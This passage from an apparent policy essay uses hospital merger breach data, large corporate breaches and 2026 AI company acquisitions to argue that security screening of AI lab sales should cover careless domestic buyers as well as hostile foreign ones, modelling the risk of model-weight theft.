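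This suggests that selling an AI lab can raise *t* even if the buyer is careful. If the sale of Halden doubled a careful buyer's *t* from 0.05 to 0.10, the chance of a leak would rise from 0.060 to 0.109. It also means that a long government review adds to the risk, because the lab spends more months with the sale in the news and its staff uncertain about their jobs. A reviewer could reduce that risk by imposing temporary protections as soon as the parties announce a deal, as CFIUS sometimes does with foreign buyers.

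The study is weaker evidence about which buyers are dangerous. When Clement separated the parties, the rise was clear for buyers, at 3.3 percentage points, but smaller and not statistically significant for the hospitals they bought. The rise among buyers would matter most if Ridgeway moved the weights to its own network. Increases seemed smaller in deals involving publicly traded hospitals, which may mean that well-managed companies handle mergers better. But the estimated effect of a publicly traded buyer switches between positive and negative depending on which other factors the calculation includes, so it is weak evidence.

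Attackers also want different things from hospitals and AI labs. Ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays, accounted for over a third of the increase before the deals closed. Someone copying model weights would want to go unnoticed. The size of the effect therefore doesn't carry over to AI labs, though distracted staff and hastily connected networks would help either kind of attacker.

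The American Hospital Association (2019) argued that mergers make patient data safer because larger systems have more money, experts and technology to devote to security. The association lobbies for hospitals and has an interest in defending their mergers, but its argument is plausible in the long run and compatible with a rise in breaches during the sale. A failing lab might well be safer after a rich and competent company takes it over, but a rich company may not spend the money on security, or may spend it too late.

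### Marriott and Change Healthcare

Two well-known breaches show how a takeover can go wrong even when the buyer is a large American company with plenty of money.

Hackers entered the reservation system of the hotel group Starwood in 2014. Marriott bought Starwood in 2016 and didn't discover the intrusion until 2018. In 2020 the British data protection regulator fined Marriott £18.4 million and estimated that the breach had affected 339 million guest records worldwide. Inspecting Marriott's network before the purchase would not have found the hackers, because they were in Starwood's. A careful buyer of Halden could also inherit an existing intrusion, so a security review would have to cover the lab as well as its new owner.

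UnitedHealth, the largest American health insurer, bought the payments company Change Healthcare in October 2022, after the Justice Department sued to block the deal on competition grounds and lost. Sixteen months later, criminals used a stolen password to log in to a Change system that didn't require a second proof of identity. The breach affected about 190 million people. UnitedHealth's chief executive told Congress that Change had relied on older technology, which his company had been working to upgrade since the purchase.

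UnitedHealth had the money that AHA thinks makes large systems safer, but it still hadn't fixed a basic weakness. A condition of the sale could have required a second proof of identity within, say, 30 days. But Marriott and Change are famous because their breaches were enormous, so we can't infer from them how often takeovers end this way.

### Sellers in financial trouble

To test whether breaches are more common when the company for sale is running out of money, Clement separated out hospitals whose deal records mentioned bankruptcy or whose operating earnings were negative in the year before the merger.

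| Hospital being bought | Breach rate for later mergers | Breach rate around the merger | Estimated effect, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Struggling | 2.1% | 5.6% | 3.5 |
| Not struggling | 3.0% | 6.4% | 4.6 |

The estimated increase was smaller for struggling hospitals, although Clement lists healthy finances in the introduction among the factors that soften a merger's effect. The difference of 1.1 percentage points is well within the margin of error, so the data don't support a firm conclusion either way. Clement suggests that hackers may find struggling hospitals less attractive, or that some of the bankrupt ones had stopped operating.

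Neither factor would protect a struggling AI lab. A ransom gang prefers a victim that can pay, but Halden's weights are worth the same to a thief whether or not Halden can pay its staff, and they remain on its servers after the service closes. The hospital figures don't confirm that failing labs will suffer more thefts. The argument for expecting more is still a good one, but it rests mainly on the previous section's reasoning about creditors, budgets and departing staff.

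### Cursor and Hugging Face

In 2026, American companies agreed to buy two well-known American AI businesses. Neither business is quite like Halden, but the deals show what the government asks when CFIUS has no role.

Cursor, made by the San Francisco startup Anysphere, is an assistant that helps programmers write code. Elon Musk's SpaceX announced in April that it could either buy Cursor or pay $10 billion to work with it, according to the Associated Press' *SpaceX buys AI coding startup Cursor for $60 billion* (2026). SpaceX chose to buy, and the deal took effect on 14 August, as Bloomberg's *Elon Musk's SpaceX gears up to take on rivals OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) reported.

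The day before closing, SatNews' *SpaceX Finalizes Regulatory Procedures to Close $60 Billion Acquisition* (2026) reported that the regulatory process had ended, but its headline doesn't identify the procedures. A merger of this size normally needs an antitrust filing. Neither the Associated Press nor Bloomberg mentioned any review of how SpaceX would protect Cursor's code and models, and no federal law required one.

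SpaceX and Cursor released their first joint model, Grok 4.5, in July, about a month before the deal closed, so a review that started at closing would have been too late to control what they had already shared. If SpaceX had instead paid the $10 billion for a partnership, there might have been no takeover to review.

OpenAI, one of Cursor's suppliers, decided to withdraw its models from Cursor from November 2026 because it couldn't be sure that the new owner, SpaceX, would respect its contract, according to The Indian Express' *Nvidia to buy Hugging Face for $12.9 billion* (2026). The two companies are commercial rivals, so OpenAI's decision isn't neutral evidence about SpaceX. But it shows that people who rely on a company may distrust its new owner for reasons unrelated to nationality, and that a contract can give them some protection when the government doesn't act.

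The chipmaker Nvidia agreed in September to buy Hugging Face, which runs a website where developers share AI models. The price is $11.9 billion plus about $1 billion in shares to keep staff, according to TechRadar's *'The planets aligned'*. The deal needs regulatory approval, and Nvidia expects it to close in the first half of 2027. The Justice Department has raised a question about competition, asking whether the purchase would give Nvidia control of a fundamental distribution point for AI, according to NDTV's *Exclusive-US DOJ is inquiring about Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face, sources say*.

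The deal also raised an obvious security question, because a break-in weeks earlier, in July, had exposed some of Hugging Face's internal datasets and user credentials, according to ITPro's *An 'unprecedented cyber incident'*. Anyone can download most of the three million models on the site, so stealing those would be pointless. But a thief might use stolen credentials to reach private files that customers keep on the site or elsewhere.

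Nvidia says its infrastructure and engineers will make Hugging Face more reliable and safer. If that's true, the sale will lower *t*, and regulatory delay will postpone the improvement. But outsiders can't easily check this, and an antitrust investigation isn't designed to. Reviewers assessing the buyer's security could have asked Nvidia for a plan and a deadline.

These deals are stronger evidence that the gap in American screening exists than that it has caused harm. Nothing in the public record suggests that SpaceX or Nvidia is a careless owner, and both are large technology companies with far more to lose than Ridgeway.

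### If the strongest states can steal from any lab

Defenders of nationality-based screening can object that the careless owner's *t* matters less than it seems. A lab at SL3 isn't expected to keep out a capable state, and Gekker and colleagues call protection against the most capable attackers one of the hardest problems in AI security. If the best intelligence services can steal weights from anyone, then Ridgeway's poor network mainly adds the risk of theft by less capable attackers.

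The formula can test this. Let *s* be the chance that a leading state steals the weights, which for now is the same for every owner, and *w* the chance that anyone else does. If the two are independent, the weights escape theft only when both fail, so

*t* = 1 − (1 − *s*)(1 − *w*).

Suppose *s* is 0.40 and the earlier values of *t* now describe only the weaker thieves. Then *w* is 0.30 for the careless owner and 0.05 for the others.

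| Buyer | *L* without theft by leading states | *L* when *s* = 0.40 | Added risk when *s* = 0.40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile | 0.525 | 0.715 | 0.279 |
| Careless and domestic | 0.307 | 0.584 | 0.149 |
| Careful and domestic | 0.060 | 0.436 | 0 |

The objection is right that the choice of owner now matters less. The careless buyer's added risk has fallen by 40 percent, from 0.248 to 0.149. The hostile buyer's has fallen by the same proportion, because stopping a state from buying the weights achieves less if it can steal them anyway. It therefore still takes about 1.9 careless sales to match one hostile sale. The ratio stays the same because both added risks contain the factor (1 − *s*), which cancels when we divide one by the other.

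Defenders of screening by nationality can point out that a state gains more by buying a lab than by stealing its weights. This is a good reason to screen hostile buyers strictly even when the weights are hard to protect, but it doesn't justify ignoring careless buyers.

The value of *s* also probably varies by owner. Stealing from a lab with SL3 protection might take a lot of a state's time and talent, while stealing from an SL1 network could be routine for a junior team. States with weaker hackers might be able to breach the SL1 network but not the SL3 lab. A careless owner therefore raises the risk of theft by states as well as criminals.

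Security that fails against the best attackers is still useful if it keeps out weaker ones, because that can limit how many people end up with the weights. An intelligence service that stole Halden's model would probably guard the copy, since it wouldn't want its enemies or terrorists to have it either. A criminal gang might sell copies to anyone who paid. If the model were good at finding weaknesses in software, a hundred criminal users could do more damage to hospitals and small companies than one careful state.

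### Weights that open models have caught up with

Another objection is that a lab running out of money has probably stopped training expensive new models, while other developers keep publishing the weights of theirs. Once anyone can download a model as good as Halden's, a thief gains little by stealing Halden's, and protecting it may not be worth $2 million a month.

The answer depends on how far the best open models trail the best closed ones. Suppose Halden's model matched the best in the world at release and open models take *m* months to reach the same level. Someone who steals it *a* months after release then has an advantage over people using open models for *m* − *a* months, or none if *a* is larger than *m*.

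| Age of Halden's model when stolen | Advantage if open models trail by 4 months | Advantage if they trail by 12 months |
|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 2 months | 10 months |
| 9 months | None | 3 months |
| 18 months | None | None |

These lags are illustrative assumptions. The true lag changes with each major release and varies by task. An open model might match Halden's at summarising documents but be much worse at finding software flaws, the kind of ability that worries governments. A reviewer would therefore have to compare the models on dangerous tasks, because an average score across many subjects could hide the difference.

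Gekker and colleagues warn that theft could erase years of technological advantage. That is hard to believe if rivals are only months behind and the thief gets only a finished model, since the advantage would soon have disappeared anyway. It's more plausible if the thief also learns what the lab planned to do next.

This is the best reply to the objection, because a lab's released model may be the least valuable thing on its servers. Halden might have a half-trained successor that is much better than anything on the market. It might also have research versions trained specially for hacking or biology, which some labs make to test how dangerous a model could become. *Closing the AI Security Gap* argues that such internal models need stronger protection than public ones. Their lack of safeguards alone adds only limited value, since people can strip the safeguards from open models too.

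*Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) calls internal models high-value targets but says they are probably no easier to steal than public models, and possibly harder. A lab can keep an internal model in one place and limit access to a few users, while a public service needs copies in several data centres. That advantage could disappear in a sale if the buyer moved everything to a new network at once, or if the few people who knew where the internal models were had already left.

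Training methods may stay valuable longer than any single model. Thiergart pointed out that they are much harder to protect than weights, because an important method can fit into a couple of lines of code. A limit on how much data can leave the network might catch someone copying an enormous file of weights, but it wouldn't catch someone copying two lines of text. A competitor could use the method to improve its future models, even if Halden's models were out of date.

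Passwords and encryption keys may remain useful too. If Cask Street bought Halden's cloud contracts and didn't change the passwords, an intruder might use them to reach a customer's systems. Changing them is cheap and takes a few days, so a reviewer could reasonably require it even for the least impressive lab.

Thiergart also argued that security remains important after a rival has caught up, because the rival may then prefer sabotage to theft. An attacker could corrupt the training data or the model without the owner noticing. Sabotage is a serious concern for a frontier lab but probably a minor one for a bankrupt lab whose model nobody uses any more. It would become serious again if Ridgeway used Halden's old model to run its warehouses and payments, even if better models were free to download.
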